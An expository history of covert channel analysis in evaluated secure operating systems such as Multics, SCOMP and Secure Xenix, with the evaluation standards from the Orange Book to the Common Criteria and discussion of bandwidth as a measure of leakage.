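The Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) ran an operating system called STOP. *Analysis of a kernel verification* describes STOP as the first commercially available operating system with a formal verification, and the first that evaluators judged against the A1 requirements for formal specification and verification. The Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* records an A1 rating.

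*Trusted software verification* (Vickers Benzel and Tavilla, 1985) describes how the developers verified the security kernel with the Hierarchical Development Methodology, a set of tools for writing and checking formal specifications. Syntactic flow analysis of the specification left 68 flows that the analysts could not prove legal, and 14 of these caused covert channels.

Gligor gives these counts but does not name the 14 flows or give their rates. The flows were almost certainly storage channels, because flow tools of this kind worked on specifications that did not describe timing. There may have been fewer than 14 separate channels. If three operations all reveal whether the same table is full, an analyst could count three flows but only one channel.

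The 14 also came only from the specification, so an A1 rating did not mean that the developers knew of every channel in the machine. The developers compared the specification with the code thoroughly but informally, by reading the two and matching them. In 1993 Gligor knew of no other significant attempt to do this for a finished system, and no formal method existed for showing that information flows in the same way in both. The flow tool never examined the code that the specification left out. Vickers Benzel and Tavilla add that researchers knew much less about verifying trusted software outside the kernel than about verifying kernels.

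### Multics

Multics was much larger. It was a time-sharing system for up to 300 or 400 users, and its TCB offered them hundreds of functions. An eight-person team began the formal evaluation in December 1982, and the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Information Systems Multics MR11.0* (1986) gave the system a B2 rating three and a half years later.

In Loepere's account, the search for channels begins with people who know the system's internals going through its mechanisms together in a closed room. Each proposes ways to use a mechanism as a covert channel, and the others criticise the proposals. The group lists the ideas, then researches each one to decide whether the channel exists, how easy it is to use, how fast it is and how to deal with it.

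The search drew on knowledge that was not built into any tool of the time. But a second group might well have produced a different list of channels, so evaluators could not easily repeat the search.

Honeywell's list had 47 candidates. Six turned out not to be channels, four were timing channels and 37 were storage channels. The company estimated the maximum rate of each, assuming the fastest processors available for Multics, and dealt with the storage channels as follows:

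| Estimated rate (bits per second) | Storage channels | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | 10 | Closed, or slowed by adding noise |
| 10 to 100 | 8 | Audited or slowed |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | Audited or documented |
| Under 1 | 11 | Ignored |
| Privileged (no rate given) | 2 | Documented |
| Generic (no rate given) | 1 | Closed |

Before treatment, 23 storage channels exceeded 1 bit per second, and ten of those exceeded 100 bits per second, which the Orange Book called "high". By the time of the rating, Honeywell had closed each of those ten or reduced it to below 100 bits per second. It did not have to bring every channel below 1 bit per second.

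### The Multics remedies and their side effects

According to Loepere, the most common type of channel involved using up a resource shared across the system, such as space on a disk pack or in a table. The usual fix was to give each process a fixed quota, which could leave some space unused. A site could instead restrict each disk pack to data of one classification, but it might then need more packs.

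Some channels came from the order in which the system allocated resources. Low requests a unit of disk space and notes which one it gets. High then requests a unit or does nothing. Low requests another unit, and if it does not directly follow the first, High probably took the one in between. Loepere suggested allocating disk space at random, which makes the channel noisier. This would probably also slow disk access, because a file's contents would no longer be close together.

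Loepere set three conditions for delaying an operation. The delay had to cover every case in which the operation could carry a signal, those cases had to be rare, and the delay could not slow the rest of the system. The last condition ruled out a simple waiting loop, which would use processor time that other users needed.

Frequent operations could not meet the second condition. The evaluators give mailboxes as an example. High can add messages to a mailbox or remove them. Low cannot read the messages, but it can see how many disk records the mailbox occupies. Mailboxes grow and shrink often in ordinary use, so forbidding these changes would be unreasonable, and a delay after each one would waste users' time.

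Honeywell responded with a limiter that counted all such events for each process, whichever channel they belonged to. After every 100 events, the limiter checked how long they had taken. If they had taken less than a second, it wrote an audit message and delayed the process until its average fell below 10 events per second. A process that performed 100 events in half a second would therefore wait about another nine and a half seconds. Administrators could adjust both thresholds. The limiter barely slowed legitimate processes, because for most events it only added one to a counter.

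The limiter counts events from all channels together, so it also restricts an attacker who combines several slow channels. The National Computer Security Center concluded that no process could transfer more than 100 bits per second through any combination of these channels.

That conclusion holds only if each event carries at most one bit. Suppose High chooses which of 16 mailboxes to enlarge. Each choice sends Low four bits but counts as one event, or perhaps two if High later has to shrink the mailbox. The limit also applies to each process separately, so two Trojan horses running at once would have twice the allowance. A process that spreads every 100 events over slightly more than a second never triggers a delay or an audit message from the limiter, yet at one bit per event it could leak more than 500 pages a day.

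Honeywell relied on auditing for slower events that Multics could not easily forbid, such as filling a whole disk pack or attaching and detaching a shared tape drive. The evaluators expected any sizeable leak to produce so many messages that an administrator would notice as soon as they read the log.

After a crash, if the Multics file system's recovery program found an inconsistency that could create a covert channel, it took the affected segment (the Multics equivalent of a file) out of service. The segment stayed unavailable until the security administrator resolved the problem by hand.

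The evaluators were less strict about timing channels, which a B2 developer did not have to look for. The limiter or other changes closed some, but Honeywell took no specific action against those in the scheduler and in page control, which moves data between memory and disk. The evaluation report describes these channels as "extremely noisy and quite slow", because a Multics program has so little information about the physical machine it runs on.

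This is hard to accept given Mullen's channel, which ran at teletype speed through page control on a busy Multics system. Gligor later put processor-scheduling channels at 5 to 300 bits per second on the fast workstations of the early 1990s, though he agreed that they were much harder to use than a noiseless storage channel.

### Two families of channel in Secure Xenix

Secure Xenix, which became Trusted Xenix and received a B2 rating, is the best documented of these systems because its developers published their measurements. A search of its source code found two basic types of storage channel.

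In a resource-exhaustion channel, High either uses up a shared resource or leaves some of it free, and Low finds out which by requesting some. The open file table, the inode table and disk space can all be used this way. The bandwidth of the inode table channel came to about 47 bits per second.

In an event-count channel, High changes a number without using up a resource. Low then reads the number directly or infers it from what the system next allocates to it. Examples include the count of free disk blocks and the numbers UNIX assigns to new processes.

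The system call semget can serve both families. It creates a set of semaphores, which are counters that programs use to take turns. Each new set takes up room in a table of limited size, which High can fill, and uses an identifier, which Low can track. If a program asks for a set that already exists, semget creates nothing, so neither channel can use that call to send information. An analyst who timed only calls of that kind would get the wrong rate for both channels.

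The distinction matters because the two families need different cures: delayed error messages for resource exhaustion, and random numbering for event counts.

### The upgraded-directory channel

An upgraded directory has a higher classification than the directory that contains it. Multilevel systems need such directories so that users can keep secret files inside an ordinary part of the file system. In the noiseless directory channel, Low creates an upgraded directory in its own directory and gives it High's classification, so Low can't see what is in it. Low then tries to remove it, which fails if High has put a file there. After a failed removal, the same directory can be used for the next bit. If the removal succeeds, Low has to create another directory first.

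The system cannot prevent this by letting only High remove the directory, because removing a directory changes its parent directory. The parent has Low's classification, so High would be writing down. The security policy therefore requires Low to remove the directory.

The channel's capacity is only about 0.74 bits per second, mainly because Low took 3,020 milliseconds to find that it could not remove a full directory. The other times Gligor gives are much shorter, at 260 milliseconds for Low to create a directory, 30 for High to create a file, and 22 for High to delete one. Gligor does not explain the long wait, but the developers may have added a three-second delay to the error return. Without those three seconds, Millen's method gives a capacity of about 6.5 bits per second.

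Gligor used this channel to separate the flaws that designers can reasonably be expected to fix from those they can't. *Fundamental* channels exist whatever the TCB's specification, because they come from sharing hardware such as a processor or a memory bus. Designers could remove *specific TCB* channels by changing the specification, but may have good reason not to. The upgraded directory channel is one of these, because closing it could break existing UNIX programs. Designers have no good reason to keep *unjustifiable* channels, and Gligor thought they should eliminate them even at class B1, where the Orange Book did not require covert channel analysis.

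### The process-identifier channel

High can signal to Low through process numbers by creating processes, which leave gaps that Low looks for. This channel is noisy because any other user who starts a program at the wrong moment also leaves a gap.

Gligor's range of 10 to 500 bits per second is for "most systems" and is not a measurement of Secure Xenix. At 500 bits per second, High could leak a page of 2,000 characters in about half a minute. Leaking the same page through the upgraded-directory channel would take about six hours.

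The much faster channel was also much easier to fix, because random numbering breaks few programs, while closing the directory channel means changing how UNIX behaves. A developer would learn very little from a channel's speed about how much work it would take to fix.

### The disk-arm channel in the VAX security kernel

Digital designed the VAX security kernel for class A1, so its engineers had to look for timing channels as well as storage channels. The fastest they measured was the bus-contention channel, the main target of the fuzzy time countermeasure. Another, the disk-arm channel, became well known because researchers disagreed about what kind of channel it was. Schaefer had thought of it first, and Paul Karger and John Wray of Digital published an analysis in 1991.

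The channel exploits the "elevator algorithm", which saves time by having the disk arm serve all requests in one direction before turning back. High's read sends the arm up or down from the cylinder Low has just read, and Low determines which way the arm moved by observing which of two further reads finishes first.

High only reads data below its own clearance, which the Bell and LaPadula rules allow. The information passes through the position and direction of the arm, which have no classification label.

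Gligor suggests distinguishing timing channels from storage channels by whether they have memory. A signal in a timing channel is lost unless Low catches it at once, while a full disk, used as a storage channel, stays full until somebody frees space. The disk arm falls between the two because it stays where High left it, as a stored value would, but only until the next request from anybody moves it. Karger and Wray put "Storage Channels" in the title of their paper, whereas Gligor listed the channel among the timing channels. This disagreement supports Wray's later doubts about the two categories.

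The choice of label had practical consequences, because the Orange Book demanded less searching and auditing for timing channels than for storage channels.

Low needs no clock to use this channel, so a measure that only makes clocks less precise may not stop it. Gligor's remedy is to hide the result of every request until the disk has finished its whole queue, which leaves the disk idle part of the time. He gives no rate for the channel, but each bit takes four disk reads. If a read took 25 milliseconds, High could send about 10 bits per second.

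### The findings compared

| System | Class | Channel | Rate (bits per second) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP | A1 | 14 flows in the kernel specification | None published by Gligor | A1 required a justification for any that remained |
| Multics | B2 | Ten fastest storage channels | Over 100 each | Closed or slowed |
| Multics | B2 | Filling a disk pack | Described only as slow | Audited |
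| Multics | B2 | Mailbox size | Up to 100 per process, at one bit per event | Limiter |
| Secure Xenix | B2, as Trusted Xenix | Inode table | About 47 | Delay on the error return, as Gligor advises |
| Secure Xenix | B2, as Trusted Xenix | Upgraded directory | About 0.74 | Left open to keep UNIX compatible |
| Secure Xenix | B2, as Trusted Xenix | Process identifiers | 10 to 500 in most systems | Random numbering, as Gligor advises |
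| VAX security kernel | Designed for A1 | Bus contention | Over 1,000, then under 10 in tests | Fuzzy time |
| VAX security kernel | Designed for A1 | Disk arm | Perhaps 10 (rough estimate) | Hiding results until the queue is empty, as Gligor suggests |

Every serious search for covert channels found some. Haigh and colleagues found them in the Secure Ada Target at the design stage. Its successor, LOCK, was built around noninterference from the start, but Gligor reports that the noninterference analysis found covert channels there too.

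*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* argues that many covert channels are inherent in the way multilevel systems allocate resources, and that the alternatives are less efficient. The paper concludes that a processor serving several levels at once seems bound to be either impractical or insecure. It recommends giving each level its own processor and connecting the processors through multilevel disk drives and network interfaces.

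The Multics quotas fit this argument because they closed channels but left disk space idle. The limiter and fuzzy time fit less well, since both slowed attackers considerably without making the system impractical. But neither closed the channels, so the argument still holds if "secure" means having no covert channels.

Channel counts are a poor guide to which system leaked most. Multics had 37 known storage channels and SCOMP at most 14, but the Multics count came from a brainstorming session about a whole operating system, while the SCOMP count came from a tool that read a kernel's specification. A better search finds more channels, which makes a system look worse. The evaluators also started from the developer's own list. Honeywell's analysis of Multics was proprietary, and the published evaluation report gives only the totals.

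Even that report was at first available only to the US government and its contractors, reportedly because it might have served as a guide to interfering with the National Security Agency's own Multics machines (Multicians, 2015). The agency shut down the last of these machines in 1998 and allowed publication in April 2015. The report does not list the flaws that the testers found and fixed, and it gives few details of how they searched for them.

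No public record establishes that anyone used one of these channels to steal classified data, but this is weak evidence that no one did. Sites could leave auditing off, the timing channels mostly left no trace, and an agency that caught a spy using one would have had good reason to keep it secret.

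## Covert channel rules after the Orange Book

The criteria that replaced the Orange Book at first kept its requirement for covert channel analysis but dropped its bit rates. European governments left the acceptance threshold to whoever specified the system, and the international standard that followed also leaves the number blank. Later versions of that standard removed the separate requirement to search for channels. Researchers have measured channels in ordinary processors that are millions of times faster than the Orange Book's acceptable rate of 1 bit per second.

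### Europe's criteria of 1991

By 1990 Britain, France and Germany had each written their own criteria, and manufacturers did not want to satisfy a different set in every country. The three governments and the Netherlands merged their work into the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC) in 1991. An Orange Book class combined a list of security features with a degree of confidence that they worked. ITSEC rated the two separately, using functionality classes for the features and levels from E0 to E6 for the confidence. Class B2 corresponded to functionality class F-B2 at level E4, B3 to F-B3 at E5, and A1 to F-B3 at E6, since A1 added no features to B3.

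Evaluators judged a system against its security target, a document that lists the threats the system faces and the functions meant to counter them. If the target contained no access controls for confidentiality, covert channels were irrelevant to the evaluation. If it did contain them, it could also set maximum acceptable bandwidths for covert channels. When a channel exceeded the stated maximum, or the target gave none, the evaluator had to decide whether to fail the system because of that channel.

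ITSEC's paragraph on covert channels gives no bandwidth figure, but a channel could have worse consequences under ITSEC than under the Orange Book. An Orange Book B2 product could keep a storage channel of 20 bits per second if its developer documented the channel and made it auditable. Under ITSEC, an evaluator who judged the same channel exploitable could give the whole system E0, the rating for inadequate confidence, unless the channel was fixed before the evaluation ended. The criteria do not explain how to decide whether a channel is exploitable, so another evaluator might have passed it.

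ITSEC also distinguished a product, which could be installed anywhere, from a system, a single installation with known users and threats. The option of stating a maximum bandwidth applied to a system's security target. Gligor recommended a similar arrangement two years later, in which each site sets its own limits.

### Covert channel analysis in the Common Criteria

Agencies from North America, Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand then developed a shared standard, the Common Criteria. It has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, which set how thoroughly developers and evaluators must examine a product. Version 2.3 of the Common Criteria (2005) has a family of requirements for covert channel analysis, labelled AVA_CCA, with three grades:

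| Requirement | Kind of search | Levels that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_CCA.1 | Informal | EAL5 |
| AVA_CCA.2 | Systematic, meaning structured and repeatable | EAL6 and EAL7 |
| AVA_CCA.3 | Exhaustive, with evidence that the search plan covers every possibility | None |

At every grade the developer had to identify the channels, estimate the capacity of each from worst-case scenarios, and describe the worst way an attacker could exploit it. The developer also had to document the search procedure, the estimation method and any assumptions, such as processor speed or cache size. The evaluator then tested a selection of the results.

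In some respects this was stricter than the Orange Book. The family does not distinguish storage channels from timing channels, so developers had to look for both from EAL5 upwards, whereas a B2 developer could ignore timing channels. Even the informal search also required the developer to supply the implementation of all the security functions, which for software means the source code. The Orange Book did not require a search of the code at B2.

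The rules on capacity were looser. The standard accepts informal engineering measurements as well as tests and does not name a method, even for EAL7. A developer could apparently have used Tsai and Gligor's simple formula at that level, although it can underestimate the rate.

AVA_CCA specifies no bit rate. The closest it comes to an acceptance test is requiring the evaluator to confirm that, given the results of the analysis, the product meets its functional requirements. A channel of any bandwidth would therefore pass this test unless those requirements set a limit.

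### A blank for the number

Functional requirements describe what a product must do, and the Common Criteria list them in a separate part of the standard. The author of a security target chooses from the list, as does the author of a protection profile, which is a reusable set of requirements for one type of product. The Common Criteria (2022) offer four requirements on "illicit information flows (i.e. covert channels)":

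- **FDP_IFF.3** limits the capacity of named types of flow to a stated maximum.
- **FDP_IFF.4** does the same and also prevents other named types altogether.
- **FDP_IFF.5** allows no illicit flows at all.
- **FDP_IFF.6** monitors named types of flow when they exceed a stated capacity.

These correspond closely to the Orange Book's options of slowing a channel, closing it or auditing it. But the requirement leaves the maximum capacity for the author to fill in, with no suggested value or unit. One author could write 1 bit per second and another a million, and both would be using the standard correctly. The standard also proposes letting administrators change the monitoring threshold or switch monitoring off, so the threshold can also change after the evaluation.

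FDP_IFF.5 is closer to noninterference than to a limit on bit rate, so it needs no bandwidth threshold. Few developers could honestly claim that a whole computer meets it. Even the proof for seL4 does not cover timing channels.

No assurance level requires an author to choose any of the four, because the levels consist only of assurance requirements. Under version 2.3, a product could therefore reach EAL7 with a careful estimate of every covert channel's capacity but no limit on any channel.

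### The search requirement disappears

In July 2005 the same governments released a draft of version 3.0 of the Common Criteria (2005) for public comment. Version 2.3, which appeared a month later, has four families in its vulnerability assessment class: covert channels, misuse, strength of security functions, and general vulnerability analysis. The draft has only one, a general vulnerability analysis labelled AVA_VAN. Version 3.1, which replaced version 2, kept the single family.

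The foreword to version 3.1 of the Common Criteria (2007) gives the general aims of the revision, which included removing redundant activities and those that "contribute little to the final assurance of a product", but it does not mention covert channels. The governments may have thought that covert channel analysis contributed little, or that it duplicated the general analysis, in which an evaluator can still look for channels. The revision also removed the families on misuse and strength, which makes the second explanation more likely because it suggests a merger rather than a judgement on covert channels in particular.

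Either way, setting a limit on covert channels no longer requires an analysis of them. In the 2022 edition, FDP_IFF.3 depends on only one other requirement, which defines the information flow policy. An author can demand that timing channels carry no more than 1 bit per second without requiring the developer to search for them systematically or estimate their worst-case capacity. An evaluator still has to check the claim, but would have much less to check it against than an evaluator at EAL5 had in 2005. This part of the standard may change again. ISO (2022), which publishes the Common Criteria as ISO/IEC 15408, lists a 2026 draft of the assurance volume.

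### The Separation Kernel Protection Profile

The most demanding use of the Common Criteria for an operating system began in June 2007, when the US National Security Agency's Information Assurance Directorate issued the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*. A separation kernel is a small operating system core that divides a computer into partitions and permits only the information flows between them that its configuration allows. "High robustness" means able to withstand extremely sophisticated and well-funded attackers, such as nation states. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber security robustness of an embedded computing system with trusted computing measures*, high robustness requires EAL6 or higher and generally requires evaluators to examine some of the hardware as well as the software, which is important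 because many covert channels do not appear in the source code.

INTEGRITY-178B, a real-time operating system made by Green Hills Software and used in aircraft, passed its evaluation in 2008. According to Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview*, it was the first and only operating system certified against the profile. Version 2.3 of the Common Criteria called for a systematic search for covert channels at EAL6. That level does not set a maximum rate, however, so a buyer would have needed the channel analysis itself to learn how many bits per second might leak from one partition to another.

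The profile lasted about four years. The sec-certs certificate database entry *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* lists it as archived on 1 September 2011. The National Security Agency's stated reason was that conformance to the profile alone did not give enough confidence that national security information would be safe once a conforming product became part of a larger system.

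Covert channels illustrate that problem, although the agency's objection was broader. The kernel's developer can analyse the channels between partitions on the hardware used in the evaluation. The company that builds the kernel into an aircraft then chooses the devices, the other software and the partition schedule, any of which can open a channel or change its capacity. The Orange Book had left this judgement to the accreditor. Withdrawing the profile stopped buyers from treating the certificate as a solution, although the problem remained.

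The profile was also hard to interpret. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, explained the choices behind the profile and corrected several errors so that future users would understand what the requirements were meant to achieve.

### SC-31 in the US government's catalogue of controls

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls for US federal computer systems, Special Publication 800-53. These controls apply to the organisation that runs a system, whereas the Orange Book classes applied to a product. One control, SC-31 ("Covert Channel Analysis"), as reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, calls for the organisation to identify the aspects of communication within the system that could become covert storage or timing channels, and to estimate the maximum bandwidth of those channels.

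Three optional enhancements go further. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* gives the wording of the first two:

1. Test a subset of the identified channels to find out which are exploitable.
2. Reduce the maximum bandwidth of the identified channels to values that the organisation defines.
3. Measure bandwidth in operational environments, as Cloudaware's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists it.

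The sequence resembles the older practice of separating real channels from potential ones, slowing them, and allowing for differences between the vendor's laboratory and the site. NIST again leaves the number blank. The enhancements also involve both measured and maximum bandwidth, which an organisation could easily confuse. A measurement gives only a lower bound on capacity, so measuring 0.8 bits per second does not show that the maximum is below 1.

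Few organisations have to do any of this. NIST selects controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems in a companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). CSF Tools marks SC-31 as not applicable in all three baselines, in the privacy baseline, and in the three baselines for industrial equipment. An agency can therefore apply the entire high-impact baseline without looking for covert channels, unless it chooses to add SC-31.

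According to NIST's guidance, covert channel analysis is useful for multilevel systems and for cross-domain systems, which pass data between networks of different classifications. It is also useful wherever information might cross between security domains without permission, as in a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to an outside network. These cases cover many more systems than the multilevel ones the Orange Book was written for.

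### Rates on shared modern hardware

The VAX bus channel carried over 1,000 bits per second before Digital slowed it down. Covert channels on current hardware can be far faster. In *Streamline*, Saileshwar, Fletcher and Qureshi (2021) sent more than 14 million bits per second through a shared cache between programs on different cores of one processor.

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, also have fast covert channels. In *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs* (2017), Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh sent over 4 million bits per second between two programs on the same GPU. Giving each program its own GPU does not necessarily close the channel. In *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent just over 70,000 bits per second between two GPUs through NVLink, the connection that joins Nvidia's chips, with about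 4.8% of the bits wrong. If the errors are random and affect 0s and 1s equally, the capacity at that signalling rate is about 50,000 bits per second.

Cloud machines are noisier because other customers' programs disturb the signal. Even so, *Hello from the Other Side* (Maurice, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports a rate of more than 360,000 bits per second between two virtual machines on Amazon's EC2 service, with error correction good enough to run a remote login session over the channel.

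| Channel | Bits per second | Time to leak a page of 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Book's "acceptable" rate | 1 | 4.4 hours |
| Two GPUs joined by NVLink | About 50,000, after correcting errors | 0.3 seconds |
| Two virtual machines on Amazon EC2 | 360,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| Two programs on one GPU | 4 million | 0.004 seconds |
| Two cores sharing a cache | 14 million | 0.001 seconds |

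These figures are best compared with the rates in Multics or the VAX kernel before their developers treated the channels, rather than with the final rates of an evaluated system. The researchers attacked hardware without defences such as time protection. They also wrote both the sending and receiving programs and tuned them for the machine. A real Trojan horse might be slower, but an attacker could tune it too, and a better program than the researchers' might be faster.

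### Why the old thresholds fell out of use

The numeric thresholds probably disappeared because most products were no longer multilevel, if they ever had been. A firewall or a database for a single company has no High and Low in the Orange Book's sense, so a universal limit of 1 bit per second would have been meaningless for it. Version 2.3 of the Common Criteria applied its covert channel family only to products with an information flow control policy, so a database with only ordinary access controls was exempt at every level. Hardware speed cannot explain the original disappearance, because ITSEC left the threshold open in 1991, long before anyone published rates like those above.

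Organisations that did handle several classifications could avoid the problem by using a separate network and computers for each. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* had recommended a similar separation and found that distributed systems were much easier to make both practical and secure. If everything on a machine has the same classification, a covert channel between two of its programs does not violate the multilevel policy. Analysts can then concentrate on the few devices that connect one level to another.

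Covert channel analysis was expensive, taking two programmer-years for Secure Xenix, and vendors could recover the cost only from the remaining customers, who needed multilevel systems. The single certificate under the Separation Kernel Protection Profile suggests that there were few of them. New hardware could also make the capacity estimates out of date within a few years.

Faster hardware then made the old limits very hard to restore. Each bit in the EC2 channel takes less than 3 microseconds, so slowing the channel to 1 bit per second with delays alone would require making each bit take about 360,000 times as long. Any delay on the memory operations that carry the signal would also slow legitimate programs. Current designs such as time protection therefore try to close hardware channels completely instead of slowing them to an acceptable rate.

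The old figures still appear in some documents, including IBM's guidelines for AIX, but no successor standard discussed here reinstated them. Cloud computing has recreated the conditions that made covert channels a concern, because customers who do not trust one another now run programs on the same processors. Their data usually carries no classification labels, and a cloud provider has to analyse the channels between customers only if a customer or regulator asks.

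## Why a bit rate alone does not show that a channel is acceptable

A covert channel can have a capacity of zero and still leak a secret. Moskowitz and Kang demonstrated this in 1994 with an imaginary noiseless channel that gets slower with use. Each use carries one bit. The first bit takes 1 tick (their unit of time), the second takes 2 and the third takes 4, and every later bit takes twice as long as the one before it. Sending n bits therefore takes

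1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks.

The capacity is the limit of n / (2ⁿ − 1) as n grows, which is zero, so the channel would pass any acceptance threshold. But High can send any four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. If a tick is a millisecond, longer messages take these times:

| Message length | Time to send |
|---|---|
| 4 bits | 15 milliseconds |
| 10 bits | 1 second |
| 14 bits (a four-digit PIN) | 16 seconds |
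| 20 bits | 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | 12 days |
| 64 bits | 585 million years |

The channel is useless for stealing an encryption key but works well for stealing a PIN. Its capacity does not reflect this difference because capacity is a long-run limit, unaffected by what happens at the start. In Moskowitz and Kang's other example, a channel carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise after that, and its capacity is also zero.

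Both examples depend on a channel that changes over time. If a channel behaves the same way on every use, n uses convey on average at most n times the capacity per use, however short the message. For such a channel, capacity tends to overstate what an attacker can do with a short message, because the codes that overcome noise most efficiently are long.

Moskowitz and Kang did not name a real system with a channel that slows down like this, but a designer could easily build one by doubling a delay after every error. An analyst who calculated the long-run rate would conclude that the delay had closed the channel, although the first few bits would still get out quickly. If the delay reset whenever a process restarted, High could send the next few bits quickly too.

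### Channels that work once

Gligor calls a channel transient if it transfers a fixed amount of data and then stops existing. Suppose a system table has 300 entries, the system frees used entries only when it restarts, and Low can see how many are left. High sends a one by taking an entry and a zero by taking none. The channel closes after High sends 300 ones, but a 256-bit key contains at most 256, so High can send the whole key before then.

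Bandwidth calculations normally apply only to channels that High and Low can keep using indefinitely. Gligor therefore thought transient channels might seem an irrelevant threat, but advised analysts to deal with any that could leak a large volume of data. A small leak can also matter, because according to the guide, a 64-bit key can be worth protecting from even a very slow channel. A transient channel could leak that key by carrying 64 bits before it vanished.

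### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion". It describes what a system's owners will tolerate as a triple (n, τ, ρ), meaning a message of n bits leaked in time τ with a fidelity of ρ per cent. The criterion includes time because a ten-bit message may be harmless if it takes a week to leak but harmful if it takes a second. It includes fidelity because a garbled message may be worthless.

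A system should satisfy both the criterion, which covers short secrets, and a limit on capacity, which covers long files sent over long periods. Owners could also tighten the criterion as their data became more sensitive, and accept slower performance in return.

Moskowitz and Kang did not suggest values for the triple or apply it to the storage channel in the same paper, in which High sends a 0 by voting to commit Low's database update and a 1 by voting to abort it. If 13 other voters each abort 5% of the time, a 0 gets through in about 51% of votes and a 1 always does. High can repeat each bit for seven votes, and Low can read a 0 if any of the seven updates succeeds. A ten-bit message then takes 70 votes and arrives intact at least 93% of the time. At ten votes a second, the owners would have to decide whether they could tolerate (10 bits, 7 seconds, 93%).

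Fidelity is the hardest of the three to set, and Moskowitz and Kang left its exact meaning open. A threshold for it has to allow for errors an attacker can correct. Suppose each bit of a 64-bit key has a 90% chance of arriving correctly. The whole key arrives intact only about once in 850 attempts, but there is a 54% chance that no more than six bits are wrong. In that case, an attacker who can test keys against encrypted text needs to try at most about 83 million of them, which a modern computer can do in seconds.

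Moskowitz and Kang said that the Pump took short messages into account, but they gave no triple for it either. Later work also looked for a second measure to put beside capacity. In 2006 Son and Alves-Foss, in *Covert Timing Channel Capacity of Rate Monotonic Real-Time Scheduling Algorithm*, calculated how much Low learns from one particular observation. They studied a scheduler for real-time systems, which have to finish tasks by fixed deadlines. In their example, High runs for either one or two units of time, a third task adds noise, and Low measures how long its own task takes:

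| Low's task takes | How often | What Low learns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 25% | High ran for one unit |
| 5 units | 50% | Nothing |
| 7 or 8 units | 25% | High ran for two units |

The capacity is half a bit per symbol, but for each symbol Low receives either a whole bit or nothing, and knows which. Son and Alves-Foss suggested that designers find the component that causes the most revealing observations and change it first, instead of adding noise everywhere.

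### A key and an archive of images

Even for a steady channel, the tolerable rate depends on what the channel could leak. Gligor's limit is 0.002 bits per second for the session key and 10,000 for the archive of satellite images, which is five million times higher. The Orange Book's figure of 1 bit per second is much too high for the key and, by Gligor's reasoning, lower than necessary for the images.

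The limit for the key is its length divided by the time it has to stay secret. For a 64-bit key and an eight-hour session, this gives 0.0022 bits per second, which Gligor rounded down to 0.002. In effect, this is a small message criterion without the fidelity requirement.

Even a limit of 0.002 bits per second may be too high, because an attacker does not need the whole key. After 3 hours and 20 minutes, High has sent 24 bits. The other 40 bits leave about a trillion possible keys, and modern hardware can search that many for a typical cipher. The calculation also holds only if the key is worthless once the session ends. An attacker who has recorded the encrypted traffic can still use the key the next day.

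The image example has a different weakness. Gligor called the threat negligible because an hour's leak would release less than 0.2% of the archive, but the channel stays open after an hour. At 10,000 bits per second, all 10,000 images would leak in about 24 days, or sooner if High compressed them. How well the limit protects the archive therefore depends on how soon the audit catches the leak.

The answer also depends on what counts as the secret. Dividing length by time gives very different limits for the same archive. The table assumes that the images lose their value after a year and that the yes-or-no answer matters for a day:

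| What must not leak in full | Length | Period | Rate must stay below (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | 1 day | 0.00001 |
| The session key | 64 bits | 8 hours | 0.002 |
| One satellite image | 2.1 million bits | 1 year | 0.07 |
| The whole archive | 21 billion bits | 1 year | 660 |

Gligor's limit of 10,000 is above every figure in the last column. The limit makes sense only if losing any small part of the archive does little harm.

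### Bits of unequal value

A capacity calculation treats every bit alike, but an attacker chooses which bits to send. The images in Gligor's example show crops in certain countries. If the program that analyses them contains a Trojan horse, it can send the result instead of the images, for instance that a wheat harvest will be 12% smaller than last year's. That takes perhaps 50 bits, which a channel of 10,000 bits per second carries in 5 milliseconds. Gligor saw part of this problem, noting in the guide that information about the source of the images might have a higher classification than the images, and that trusted software might need to process it separately.

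Millen observed that a site's most valuable information was probably its 512-bit encryption key. At 1 bit per second, the rate the Orange Book called acceptable, a channel would leak the whole key in about eight and a half minutes.

The harm also depends on who receives the data. Gligor thought that channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable in a B2 system that held only Secret and Top Secret data and could leak it only to people with at least a Secret clearance. The same rates might be unacceptable in an A1 system with a wider range of users.

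A bit rate is also a poor guide to whether anyone will use the channel. According to Millen, an attacker has to plant a Trojan horse, have it find and encode the sensitive data, run a receiving program at the same time, and avoid setting off an alarm for as long as the leak takes. Researchers had long wondered whether any malicious party had really tried this. Millen reports that Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, answered "Yes" at a workshop in the 1990s. Morris was in a position to know, but Millen gives no details of any case.

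### Several slow channels

An attacker can combine channels, so a limit on each one does not limit their combined rate. If a system has five channels of 0.002 bits per second each and High can use them all at once, Gligor's session key leaks in 1 hour and 47 minutes instead of nearly nine hours.

Honeywell estimated that eleven storage channels in Multics each carried under 1 bit per second, and ignored them. Together, they could have carried almost 11 bits per second in the worst case, enough to leak a 64-bit key in about six seconds. The real total was probably lower, since some channels would have been well below 1 bit per second and others may not have been usable together.

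### The chance of guessing the secret

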